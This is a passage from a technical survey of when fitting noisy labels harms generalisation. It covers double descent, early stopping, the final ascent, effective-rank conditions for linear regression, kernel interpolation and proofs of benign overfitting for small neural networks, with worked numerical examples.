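The second descent compares a large interpolating network with one near the threshold, which is a weak baseline. In an invented example where 20% of the labels are wrong, a network near the threshold ends with 35% clean error and a much wider one ends with 20%, so the graph shows a second descent of 15 points. But if the wide network had only 12% clean error before it fitted the wrong labels, fitting them raised its error by 8 points. Measuring that increase requires comparing the network with an early-stopped network of the same size.

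Wen and colleagues trained WideResNet16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, using width factors of 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2, 3 and 4. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the widest network had about 16 times as many as the narrowest. They trained each network for 200 epochs, repeated every run four times, and recorded validation accuracy at the best and last epochs.

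Accuracy at the best epoch was nearly the same for every width, while accuracy at the last epoch rose with width, quickly at first and then more slowly. The extra weights reduced the damage from continuing to train but evidently did not help the networks learn the task better. Even at width factor 4, the largest that Wen and colleagues tried, accuracy was lower at the last epoch than at the best one. They plot the gap but don't give a figure for it. Some accuracy was therefore still lost to fitting the wrong labels at that width, and a fourfold range of widths is too narrow to show whether the loss would eventually vanish.

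Their theorem for linear classifiers predicts this pattern. It gives a lower bound on the error of an interpolating classifier. The bound falls as the ratio of parameters to examples rises, but it stays above zero at any fixed ratio. Proofs of benign overfitting usually require that ratio to grow without limit.

Nakkiran and colleagues report some results that favour long training. With 10% label noise, test error in some runs ended below its first minimum, so stopping when it first rose would have left a higher error. These runs used half as much label noise as those of Wen and colleagues and up to 20 times as many epochs, among other differences, and it isn't clear which difference matters. As in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiment with cats and dogs, a lower final error doesn't show that the wrong labels did no harm.

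Nakkiran and colleagues also found that double descent over size usually disappeared with early stopping, when they took each network at its best epoch. Their hypothesis predicts this for networks that never reach the threshold. The exception was ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with no added noise, where a hump remained. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping may explain why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally show no double descent. If so, the hump occurs mainly when networks are trained past their best epoch, which practitioners often avoid.

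### When the largest networks do worse

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman found that with enough label noise, test error can rise again after the second descent of double descent, so that a network of intermediate width does best. They call this rise the final ascent; the usual double descent curve ends with test error still falling. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST, and ResNet34s and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

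The table shows some of the conditions tested. Symmetric noise changes labels at random, while asymmetric noise changes them in a way that depends on the class, as human mistakes often do.

| Dataset | Training images | Loss | Weight decay | Label noise | Final ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | Squared | 0.0005 | 20% symmetric | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | Squared | 0.001 | 20% symmetric | Yes |
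| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Cross-entropy | 0.0005 | 40% symmetric | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Cross-entropy | 0.0005 | 30% asymmetric | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | Cross-entropy | 0.001 | 60% symmetric | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | Cross-entropy | 0.001 | 60% symmetric | Yes |
| MNIST | 30,000 | Squared | 0.001 | 60% | No |
| MNIST | 3,000 | Squared | 0.001 | 60% | Yes |

The final ascent, where wider networks start to do worse, does not begin at one fixed noise level or width. More data delays it, and a stronger penalty on the weights makes it appear at lower noise. The choice of loss also matters. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and the same weight decay, 20% noise produced the ascent under squared loss, but 60% did not under cross-entropy. These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, whose networks improved steadily with width at 20% noise. They used a weight decay of 0.0005, and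 at that setting Xue and colleagues saw no final ascent at 20% noise either.

A penalty designed to curb overfitting makes the largest networks compare worse because it improves networks of intermediate width most. Methods designed to resist wrong labels had the same effect. With one of them, ELR, a final ascent appeared on the full CIFAR-10 at only 40% symmetric noise.

Xue and colleagues explain the shape with a linear model that has p random features of d inputs. They split its expected test error into three parts:

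expected error = bias² + variance from clean sources + variance from label noise.

Bias² is the error that would remain after averaging the model over many training sets, and it falls as the model gets wider. The clean variance, which comes from the random choice of inputs and features, rises and then falls. The variance from label noise rises with width. It is proportional to κ = σ²/(n/d), where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of examples, so more noise raises it and more data lowers it. When κ is large enough, the increase in this variance outweighs the improvement in the other two terms.

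Without a penalty on the weights, their formula for the third part reduces to κ times the smaller of p/d and 1. This part stops rising when p reaches d, so widening the model further doesn't increase the error from noise. With a penalty, it rises more gradually and is still rising at larger widths, which fits the finding that a stronger penalty makes the final ascent easier to see.

However, the theorem assumes far more examples than inputs, and a linear function of the inputs can't match that many noisy labels, however many random features lie in between, so the theorem doesn't cover interpolation. The experiments bear on benign overfitting more directly, particularly those on MNIST, where a final ascent also appeared without a weight penalty once the noise was high enough. But they measure test loss, which depends on how far off each output is as well as on whether the predicted class is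 right, so loss can rise without an equal rise in wrong answers. The safest conclusion is that enlarging a network does not reliably prevent harm from noisy labels, especially with few examples.

### What happens inside a network during the second descent

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, looked for the mechanism inside the network. They trained three plain fully connected networks, with two, four and six hidden layers, on CIFAR-10. They changed each training image's label to a different class with 30% probability. They trained the largest network for 100,000 epochs and the other two for a million.

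Only the largest network had a second descent in test loss. For about 100 epochs it fitted only the correctly labelled images. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and test loss rose until about epoch 7,000, when it started to fall again. The other two networks eventually fitted the wrong labels about as well, but their test loss never came back down in this way, so fitting all the noise was not enough to cause a second descent.

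To see how a network handles correct and wrong labels, Kubo and colleagues compared its internal activity on the two kinds of image. Take the roughly 3,500 frogs labelled "frog" and the 1,500 labelled as something else. At each hidden layer they averaged the activations over each group, giving two lists of numbers, a and b, and computed the cosine similarity

a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

A value of 1 means the two averages point in the same direction, and lower values mean the layer separates the groups. The result is an average over the ten classes.

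Similarity fell during training, most in the layers closest to the output, starting when the network began to fit the wrong labels in earnest. The largest and middle networks separated the groups about equally well, and the smallest separated them less. Kubo and colleagues propose that a small part of the network learns the general patterns while the rest memorises the exceptions. They also found a single unit in the second hidden layer of the largest network whose activation grew far larger than the others' at about the time test loss began to fall. They suggest that this unit helps compress the input patterns.

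Neither observation fully explains the recovery. The middle network separated the groups as well as the largest, and all three networks eventually developed unusually large activations, but only the largest had a second descent. Some separation is also unavoidable, because a network that classifies one frog as "frog" and another as "truck" must represent them differently by the output layer.

Kubo and colleagues call the final state of the largest network "benign overfitting" because the network fits the wrong labels well and has recovered from an earlier rise in test loss. This is weaker than the strict claim, since they used one dataset size and did not compare the network with the best possible predictor. Their measurements are even consistent with tempered overfitting. In the two larger networks, misclassified test images produced activity similar to that of mislabelled training images,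 as we would expect if the memorised labels were affecting new predictions. This similarity is weak evidence, however, because the network assigns both groups of images to the wrong class, which by itself would make the layers near the output respond similarly.

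## Proofs for linear and kernel models

Proofs can show that excess risk falls to zero as the data grow, which experiments on a fixed dataset cannot. The clearest proofs concern models much simpler than a deep network. In linear regression, a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's features. A kernel machine does the same with a very large, fixed set of features computed from the input. Both can fit noisy labels exactly, and theorists can calculate how much this affects predictions on new data.

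### How weak directions absorb noise

Suppose a shopper gives each mango a numerical score, and a copyist adds a random error with variance σ² to every score. Each record lists the mango's colour and softness, along with 100,000 measurements unrelated to quality, such as tiny differences in skin texture. Each of these measurements barely varies between mangoes, but together they form a pattern almost unique to each fruit. A model can predict the true score from colour and softness, then use the pattern to reproduce the copyist's error on each recorded mango. A new mango has a different pattern, so these adjustments hardly change its prediction.

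The size of the remaining effect follows from a short calculation. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the faint measurements and S their sum. The measurements of recorded mango i form a list of numbers wᵢ whose squares add up to about S. To reproduce the error εᵢ, the model adds (εᵢ/S)wᵢ to its weights. This shifts its prediction for mango i by about εᵢ and its predictions for other mangoes by very little. For a new mango with measurements w, the n corrections add up to

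(ε₁(w₁·w) + … + εₙ(wₙ·w)) / S.

Each product wᵢ·w is a sum of many small terms with random signs, and its variance is λ₁² + λ₂² + …. The total therefore has variance

σ² × n × (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)².

With N equally variable measurements, this simplifies to σ²n/N. For 1,000 records and 100,000 faint measurements, the copyist's errors add 1% of their variance to the error on new mangoes. With 2,000 faint measurements, they would add about 50%, because the patterns of different mangoes overlap much more.

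The minimum-norm interpolator, which gradient descent reaches in linear regression if all weights start at zero, uses different features to fit the true scores and the errors, without anyone having to specify which features matter. Colour and softness vary a lot, so small weights on them are enough to fit the true scores. The copyist's errors don't follow colour or softness, and the sum of squared weights needed to fit them is smallest when the fit is spread over all the faint measurements.

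### The two effective ranks

Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this succeeds for linear regression in general. They describe the inputs by their principal directions, which are uncorrelated combinations of the features, ordered by variance so that λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. If the first k directions are set aside, two quantities measure how many directions the rest effectively contain:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

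R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

These are the effective ranks. If the remaining N directions have equal variance, both ranks equal N. If a few of those directions account for most of the variance, both ranks are much smaller than N.

The critical index k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant above 1 whose value the proof leaves open. The first k* directions count as strong and the others as weak. As long as k* is below a certain fraction of n, the excess risk caused by label noise is of order

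σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy labels, and an ordinary regression on the strong directions alone would have it too. The term n/R_{k*} is the extra error from interpolating, and it matches the mango calculation. Bartlett and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form, so noise becomes harmless only if both terms go to zero. If k* exceeds the allowed fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a fixed multiple of σ².

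Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 10 strong directions with variance 1, and all the weak directions have the same small variance. The table shows the excess risk from noise as a multiple of σ².

| Weak directions | k*/n | n/R | Sum, ignoring constants | Closer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Both models are overparameterised, but only the first comes close to benign overfitting. The sums ignore the theorem's unspecified constants, which matter in the second row, where 2,000 weak directions satisfy r_k ≥ 1,000b only if the constant b is at most 2. If b is larger, the theorem guarantees only that the excess risk is at least some fixed multiple of σ².

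The last column uses an approximation from earlier work, as given in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026). Each direction has a score sᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), which measures how fully the model learns it on a scale from 0 to 1, and κ is set so that the scores add up to n. If D is the sum of the squared scores, fitting the noise adds σ²D/(n − D) to the risk. With 2,000 weak directions, each of them has a score of about 0.495, so D is about 500 and the added risk is about σ², the variance of the noise itself.

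### Weak directions can absorb the signal too

A small noise term is not enough to make overfitting benign, because the weak directions can also absorb part of the true pattern. They affect the strong weights in almost the same way as ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. If there are n training examples and the weak variances add up to S, the model shrinks the weight on a strong direction with variance 1 to about n/(n + S) times its true value.

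Suppose each of the 100,000 weak directions in the example has variance 0.0001. Then S is 10 and the strong weights shrink by about 1%. If each weak direction has variance 0.01 instead, S is 1,000 and the strong weights shrink by half. The noise term is still small, but the model misses about a quarter of the signal's variance. This error is the bias, and Bartlett and colleagues control it by requiring r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance, to be small compared with n. r₀ is 20 in the first case and 1,010 in the second.

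The conditions require the variances to decline slowly enough for many weak directions to share the noise, while their sum stays small. For a fixed problem with infinitely many directions, few rates of decline meet both requirements. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances of the form 1/(k^α (ln(k+1))^β) and find benign overfitting only when α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1, which rules out variances that decline as 1/k^1.1.

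Benign overfitting can occur under much broader conditions when the number of directions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples, n. Even if the variances of the original directions fall off exponentially, adding a little independent noise to every input coordinate can make overfitting benign, as long as the noise is not exponentially small in n. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the more typical way for benign overfitting to arise. But it doesn't apply to images of a fixed resolution, because the number of pixels stays the same as the number of examples grows.

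### How much depends on the assumptions

Imanov and colleagues show that a tiny change in the inputs can break the conditions. Their result can be reproduced with 1,000 examples, one direction with variance 1 and a million weak directions, each with variance 0.000001. By their approximation, noise then adds about 0.2% of σ². If 1,000 of the weak variances rise to 0.001, noise adds about 17% of σ², even though no variance has changed by more than a thousandth of the largest. The 1,000 raised directions are too weak for the model to learn properly but strong enough to take up much of the noise.

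By contrast, adding a few directions with extremely high variance hardly changes the effect of noise. The variances near the threshold κ matter most in deciding whether overfitting is benign. This makes the theory hard to apply to real data, because an estimate of the input variances can look accurate overall and still be wrong near κ.

Whether overfitting is benign also depends on which measure of weight size training keeps small. Gradient descent favours a small sum of squares, but Adam, an optimiser widely used for deep networks, can favour making the largest weight as small as possible. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, prove that overfitting can be benign in that case too, although their sufficient condition is stricter. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak directions, the condition requires variances in the weak directions to be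 well below 0.01 for the sum of squares and well below 0.0000001 for the largest weight.

Minimising the sum of the absolute weights does not always give benign overfitting. For inputs made of scaled random signs, Barzilai and Shamir prove that, with a probability that doesn't shrink as the data grow, the excess risk grows at least in proportion to σ² log n. Earlier proofs of benign overfitting for this method assumed Gaussian inputs, and the new result shows that they depend on that assumption.

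Bartlett and colleagues also assume that each input is a linear mixture of independent components. They point out that this assumption is false even for the linear approximation that describes very wide neural networks, so their theorem doesn't apply directly to those networks. They leave extending the theorem to deep networks as an open problem.

### Kernels when the task stays fixed

Mallinar and colleagues asked what happens to kernel machines when the data grow and the number of input dimensions doesn't. A kernel has its own list of directions, called eigenfunctions, and an eigenvalue for each one plays the role of the variance λᵢ. How quickly the eigenvalues shrink determines the type of overfitting:

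| Eigenvalue of the i-th direction | Example | Limiting test error when interpolating |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i (log i)^α), with α > 1 | No familiar kernel | σ² (benign) |
| 1/i^α, with α > 1 | Laplacian kernel, infinitely wide ReLU network | ασ² (tempered) |
| 1/i^(log i), or faster decline | Gaussian kernel | Infinite (catastrophic) |

The benign row matches the narrow range that Bartlett and colleagues found. (A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. With suitable starting weights, training an infinitely wide network of such units is equivalent to using a particular kernel.)

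These test errors include the noise in the test labels, so the excess risk in the tempered case is (α − 1)σ². The result follows from the same scores sᵢ as before, again chosen to add up to n. Test error is σ²n/(n − D), where D is the sum of the squared scores. When the eigenvalues decline as 1/i^α, D approaches (1 − 1/α)n, so test error approaches ασ².

For the Laplacian kernel with d-dimensional inputs, and for the infinitely wide ReLU network with inputs on a sphere, α is (d + 1)/d, so the excess risk is about σ²/d. Fitting the noise therefore adds about 20% of the noise variance to the test error in five dimensions and about 2% in 50, however much data there is.

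The relevant dimension is that of the surface on which the data lie, which may be much smaller than the number of input values. A colour image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, but photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Even so, the formula suggests why a Laplacian kernel could fit wrong labels on MNIST with so little harm. If the digits vary in a few dozen independent ways, noise would cause a small but lasting increase in error.

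A positive ridge penalty makes all these kernels benign, because the model no longer has to fit the noise. Early stopping has a similar effect, which is consistent with Mallinar and colleagues' experiments, where the clean error of early-stopped networks approached zero.

The derivation is not fully rigorous. Mallinar and colleagues prove how a formula for test error behaves as n grows, but the formula comes from statistical physics methods that rely on approximations. It assumes that the kernel's eigenfunctions behave enough like independent random features, which researchers would need to check for each kernel. In simulations with pure-noise labels on spheres in 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels behaved as predicted.

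The formula can be checked in one dimension, where its predicted excess of σ² is noticeably off. As the data become dense, the Laplacian interpolator comes to resemble straight lines joining neighbouring points. At a fraction u of the way between two points, its prediction contains 1 − u times one label's noise plus u times the other's, so the variance is σ²((1 − u)² + u²). This averages ⅔σ² over all positions. The formula gives the right category, but its 20% for five dimensions is best read as an estimate.

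### Why smooth interpolation fails in a fixed dimension

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, prove that the Laplacian kernel is not benign in any fixed odd dimension, and they expect the same in even dimensions. With probability approaching 1, the excess risk stays above a positive constant as the amount of data grows. Adjusting the kernel's width, which sets how far each training point's influence reaches, doesn't help, even if the user chooses the width after seeing the data.

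The proof covers every kernel width in two cases, depending on how the width compares with the typical distance between neighbouring inputs, which is proportional to n^(−1/d). If the kernel is relatively wide, the fitted function changes gradually, so an error at a noisy training point extends over a region around it whose radius is a fixed fraction of the distance to the next point. Each region has a volume proportional to 1/n, and there are about n of them, so together they cover a fixed share of all possible inputs. If the kernel is much narrower, the function drops back towards zero between the training points and misses much of the true pattern.

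Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, extend the argument from one kernel to smooth interpolation in general. They measure the roughness of a function by its Sobolev norm, which combines the size of the function and of its derivatives up to order k. A second number, p, sets how heavily the norm weights large values. Their theorem applies to any function that fits the noisy data exactly and whose norm is within a constant factor γ of the smallest possible. Once there are enough data, its excess risk is at least

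C × γ^(−pd/(kp − d)),

where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on n.

The theorem covers k between d/p and 1.5d/p. For p = 2 and five-dimensional inputs, this range is 2.5 to 3.75, which includes the Laplacian kernel's smoothness, k = 3. Below the lower limit, the functions may not have well-defined values at single points. The upper limit probably comes from the method of proof, since the Gaussian kernel produces even smoother functions and does worse in Mallinar and colleagues' analysis. Buchholz had earlier covered the same range for p = 2, but only for the minimum-norm solution.

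The guarantee weakens quickly as functions become less smooth. With d = 5, p = 2 and k = 3, allowing twice the minimum norm divides the guaranteed excess risk by 1,024. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out benign overfitting by functions that are much rougher than necessary.

### Adding narrow spikes

In 2023, Haas and colleagues showed how to exploit this gap by adding narrow spikes to a kernel. Karhadkar and colleagues cite the work as evidence that kernel interpolation can approach the best possible risk if the user chooses the width appropriately. The idea is to use two widths at once, by replacing an ordinary kernel K with

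K(x, z) + a × N(x, z),

where a is a small positive number and N is a kernel that equals 1 when x and z coincide and falls to almost zero within a tiny distance.

If no two training inputs are within that distance of each other, N is almost zero except between an input and itself. Finding the weights α then amounts to solving (K + aI)α = y, where K is now the table of similarities between training inputs, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of noisy labels. These are the equations for ridge regression with penalty a. Away from the training points, the spikes vanish, so the predictions match those of ridge regression, which doesn't fit the noise. At each training point, a spike adds exactly the difference between the ridge prediction and the noisy label.

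In the mango square, spikes with a radius of 0.001 around 1,000 recorded mangoes would cover about 0.3% of the area. As the shopper collects more records, narrower spikes can make this share go to zero. The spikes' steep sides make the Sobolev norm far larger than necessary, so this example doesn't conflict with Karhadkar and colleagues' theorem. Rakhlin and Zhai's theorem doesn't apply either, because it concerns a Laplacian kernel with a single width.

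Benign overfitting is therefore possible with low-dimensional inputs, but only if the learning method favours spikes. Standard kernels don't, and ridge regression could give the same predictions on new inputs as a kernel designed to favour them. Mallinar and colleagues note that very wide and deep networks may have such spikes.

### Classification with a fixed ratio of parameters to examples

Wen and colleagues prove a similar split for classifiers when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. Their inputs form two overlapping clouds, one for each class. The true label y is +1 or −1, and the input is

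x = yμ + random Gaussian noise,

where the vector μ points from the midpoint towards the centre of the +1 cloud. Each training label flips with probability q, and there are m parameters per example, with m fixed and greater than 1. Stochastic gradient descent trains a linear classifier, which converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the two labelled groups, wrong labels included.

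The theorem gives three results, all of which hold with high probability:

- If no labels are flipped, the interpolating classifier's error falls to zero as a power of n.
- If some labels are flipped, its clean error is at least the smaller of 2.3% and (q/(cm)) × e^(−cm/q), where c is a constant, however large n becomes.
- If some labels are flipped but training stops at the right moment during the first pass, with a small enough learning rate, clean error again falls to zero as a power of n.

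Early stopping helps because the first updates push the weights mainly along μ. The classifier later has to rely on the random parts of individual inputs to fit the flipped labels. When the number of parameters is only a fixed multiple of the number of examples, these random parts overlap enough with new inputs to cause errors. The effective-rank formula for regression leads to the same conclusion, because with m weak directions per example the term n/R stays at about 1/m.

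The theorem proves that the loss doesn't vanish, but gives only a lower bound on its size. If the unspecified constant c were 1, then with 20% of labels flipped and two parameters per example, the error would be at least about 0.0005%. The real error may be much larger, but this bound is too weak to explain the drops of several points in experiments on image networks. The theorem does show that label noise, model size and stopping time can interact in this way.

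The theorem also requires the distance between the clouds, relative to their spread, to grow at least as fast as √(log n). The classes therefore become easier to separate as the number of examples grows, which doesn't happen in a fixed task.

Proofs that similar classifiers overfit benignly let m grow with the data, for instance in proportion to log n or n. But when Wen and colleagues simulated the clouds with 40% of labels flipped, they kept finding harmful overfitting despite these proofs. Reaching a limit can require very large models, so a proof of benign overfitting doesn't show that it occurs at a particular size.

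### When an exact fit delays learning

Fitting every label can harm a model's predictions even if all the labels are correct. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a linear problem with one informative direction and d uninformative ones. The inputs have variance γ > 1 along the informative direction and variance 1 along each of the others. The correct output is the input's position along the informative direction, rescaled to have variance 1, so a model that always predicts zero has a test error of 1.

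In their main example γ is 100 and d is 50,000. The informative direction contributes only 100 of each training input's squared length of 50,100. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore fits the labels mostly with uninformative directions, which differ from one input to the next. It gives the informative direction a fraction γn/(d + γn) of the correct weight, so it needs about d/γ = 500 examples to reach half. This restates the bias condition of Bartlett and colleagues, since r₀ here is 501.

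Ranade and Sahai compare this with the best linear predictor that one can build as a weighted sum of the training inputs. It becomes useful at around d/γ² = 5 examples. Their formulas give these test errors:

| Training examples | Exact fit | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

The exact fit needs 500 examples to reach the error that the best predictor reaches with 15. The best predictor has to overshoot the training labels to give the informative direction nearly its full weight. Every training label in the model is 1, and with 100 examples the best predictor outputs about 5.7 on each training input. The uninformative parts cause this overshoot because they match perfectly on a training input, but they largely cancel on a new one.

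An ordinary training algorithm can find such a predictor. Ranade and Sahai ran one pass of stochastic gradient descent over 100 examples, with a large learning rate. By their formulas, test error falls to about 0.07 while training error rises to about 24. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Going through the same examples again makes the predictions on them unstable and increases the test error.

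In this deliberately artificial model, all training inputs have the same value along the informative direction, and their uninformative parts are exactly perpendicular to each other. Ranade and Sahai report that a companion paper finds the same delay when the training and test data come from one random distribution. Linear predictors need to overshoot, but Ranade and Sahai describe a nonlinear way of combining examples that avoids this.

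Comparing the best and last epochs would miss this excess error, because the last epoch can also be the best. If gradient descent takes small steps on all 100 examples at once, test error falls throughout training, from 1 to 0.70, although the best predictor reaches 0.048.

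## Proofs for trained neural networks

The linear and kernel proofs assume a fixed set of features, whereas a neural network changes its features as it trains. Since 2022, theorists have proved benign overfitting for small networks trained by gradient descent, but nearly always for inputs with far more dimensions than there are training examples. They have also proved tempered or catastrophic overfitting, mostly for inputs with fewer dimensions.

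### How a network can isolate a wrong label

Most proofs of benign overfitting in networks use some version of the two-cloud model that Wen and colleagues used for linear classifiers. The correct label y is +1 or −1, and the input is

x = yμ + z.

The signal μ is the same vector for every example. The noise z is a list of d random numbers, and each example has its own. Some of the training labels are wrong. (The word "noise" has two meanings here. Label noise means wrong labels, while z is variation in the inputs that has nothing to do with the label.)

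When d is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. If each number in a noise vector z has variance 1, the dot product of z with itself is about d, but the dot product of two different noise vectors is typically only about √d in size. Each example's noise therefore identifies it almost uniquely.

Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with 100,000 dimensions, the signal has length 10, and 5 labels are wrong. A simple classifier multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results. It scores a new or training input by taking the dot product of that input with the average, and predicts +1 if the score is positive. The table shows what contributes to the score, with positive numbers favouring the label in the second column.

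| Input | Label | Its own noise | Signal | Random overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example, correct label | Given label | +1,000 | +90 | about ±33 |
| Training example, wrong label | Given label | +1,000 | −90 | about ±33 |
| New example | Correct label | 0 | +90 | about ±33 |

The classifier fits every training label because each training example's own noise outweighs everything else. A new example has no such noise term, so the classifier gets it wrong only if the random overlap outweighs the signal, which happens about 0.3% of the time. The five wrong labels do a little harm by reducing the signal's contribution from 100 to 90.

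For the classifier to keep predicting new examples well, the signal has to become stronger as the dimension grows. With a million dimensions and the same signal, the classifier still fits every label, but the random overlap grows to about ±100 and the error on new examples rises to more than 18%.

A network trained over many steps is harder to analyse, because some examples could gain much more influence than others. Many proofs avoid this problem by requiring the overlaps to stay small in total even if they all have the same sign. An example's own noise contributes about d, and its overlaps with n other examples could add up to about n√d. The example's own contribution is larger only if d is greater than n², which is roughly where the condition in many of the theorems comes from.

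### Networks with one hidden layer

*Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) proves benign overfitting for a network with one hidden layer of any width. The hidden units use a smoothed version of the leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Gradient descent trains the hidden weights, while the output weights keep their random starting values. Training minimizes the logistic loss, which never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues.

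The theorem requires d to be at least a constant times n² log n, and also at least a constant times n‖μ‖², where ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal. The signal must not be too weak, the learning rate and starting weights must be small, and the share of wrong labels, η, must be below some unspecified constant. An adversary may choose which labels to flip. With high probability, the trained network then fits every training label, and its error on noisy test labels is at most

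η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)),

where C is a constant. The exponent resembles the simple classifier above, for which the squared ratio of signal to random overlap is also about n‖μ‖⁴/d. If n‖μ‖⁴ grows faster than d, the second term goes to zero. For labels flipped at random, that is benign overfitting in the strict sense.

The main step in the proof shows that the loss on every training example falls at about the same rate, so the wrong labels never dominate training. Frei and colleagues also show that the weights move far from their starting values after a single step, so the result does not depend on the approximation that treats a very wide network as a kernel machine. The theorem shows that a network can overfit benignly, but on a task that doesn't need a network. A straight boundary already separates the two clouds well, and Chatterji and Long had proved a similar result for linear classifiers.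 According to Karhadkar and colleagues, a later proof by Xu and colleagues covers clusters that no straight boundary can separate, but it requires d to grow at least as fast as n⁵.

At about the same time, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a sharp transition between good and bad generalisation. Each of their inputs has two patches, one containing the signal yμ and the other only noise. The network applies the same m filters to both patches, raises each positive response to a power q greater than 2, and combines the results with fixed output weights. Gradient descent trains the filters from small random starting values.

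Training is then a race between learning the signal and memorising the noise. All n examples strengthen a filter's response to the signal, but only one example strengthens its response to that example's noise. Because of the power q, a response grows faster as it gets larger, so an early lead becomes decisive. The time needed to learn the signal is proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q, and the time needed to memorise an example's noise is proportional to n divided by the noise's length to the power q. The second time divided by the first is

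n × SNR^q,

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the length of the signal divided by the length of the noise.

If this quantity is large enough, the network learns the signal first, and both its training and test loss can become very small. If it is small enough, the network memorises the noise first, and its training loss still becomes very small but its test loss stays above a positive constant. With q = 3 and 1,000 examples, the switch happens when the signal is about a tenth as long as the noise, ignoring logarithmic factors.

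All the labels in this model are correct. In the favourable case the network fits them by learning the signal and memorises almost none of the noise, so the theorem supports only the claim that a network with zero training error can generalise well. Cao and colleagues say that adding wrong labels would not change their main message, but their theorem doesn't cover wrong labels. It also requires even more dimensions than the theorem by Frei and colleagues. For q = 3, d must grow at least as fast as m⁴n⁴.

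### Needing fewer dimensions

Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*, reduced the required input dimension from n² log n to a constant times n. They again trained the hidden layer of a leaky ReLU network, but with the hinge loss, which reaches exactly zero once the network fits every label by a fixed margin. Training therefore stops after a finite number of steps. They proved that the size of the resulting weights is within a constant factor of a natural minimum.

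A network with small weights has to rely on the signal to fit the training labels, because memorising every label separately requires larger weights. Suppose k of the n labels are wrong, and let γ be the share of an input's squared length that comes from the signal. Memorising all n labels requires weights with a squared size of about n, while using the signal for the correct labels and memorising only the wrong ones requires about 1/γ + k. With 1,000 examples, 50 wrong labels and γ = 0.02, the squared size is about 1,000 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

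This argument doesn't need every pair of examples to be nearly perpendicular. It needs only that no combination of the noise vectors comes close to cancelling out, which holds with high probability once d is a large enough multiple of n. If the signal is strong enough and k is a small enough share of n, the clean test error is at most

exp(−C × d/k),

where C depends on how leaky the units are. A matching lower bound has the same form with a different constant. If γ is less than a small constant divided by d, the signal is too weak and the clean error is at least one in eight.

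The lower bound shows that when a fixed share of the labels is wrong, strict benign overfitting requires the dimension d to grow faster than the number of examples n. If 5% of labels are wrong and d stays at 10 times n, then d/k, the ratio of the dimension to the number of wrong labels, stays at 200. The clean error may be tiny, depending on the constant, but it never goes to zero. Wen and colleagues reached the same conclusion for linear classifiers with a fixed number of parameters per example.

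### When the noise carries information

Xu and Chen argue in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that the signal-plus-noise model underestimates how well networks generalise from long-tailed data. An unusual photograph contains a lot of detail specific to that image, which the model treats as noise. The results of Cao and colleagues and an extension by Kou and colleagues therefore predict that a network will memorise the detail and generalise badly. But experiments on long-tailed image datasets, by Feldman and Zhang among others, suggest that memorising unusual examples can help a network generalise.

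In the earlier model, noise has the same distribution in every class. Xu and Chen let each class vary in its own way. Cats might differ mainly in the pattern of their fur, for instance, and lorries in the shape of their cargo. A network that memorises one cat's unusual fur may then recognise another cat with similar fur. They model the noise of class k as A_k ζ, where ζ is a list of random numbers and the matrix A_k determines the directions in which that class varies. The important quantity for classes k and j is

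(n_k/n_j) × ‖A_kᵀA_k‖² / ‖A_kᵀA_j‖²,

where n_k and n_j are the numbers of training examples in the two classes. The second factor is large when the noise in class k resembles other noise from class k more than it resembles noise from class j.

They prove that a two-layer convolutional network has low error on all examples if the signal is strong. If the signal is weak, error is still low on long-tailed examples when the quantity above is large for every other class. If the signal and that quantity are both small, the error stays above a positive constant. The formula also suggests that adding examples of one class can raise the error on unusual members of another. The evidence for this is weaker because the formula gives an upper bound on the error, and the bound can rise without the error rising.

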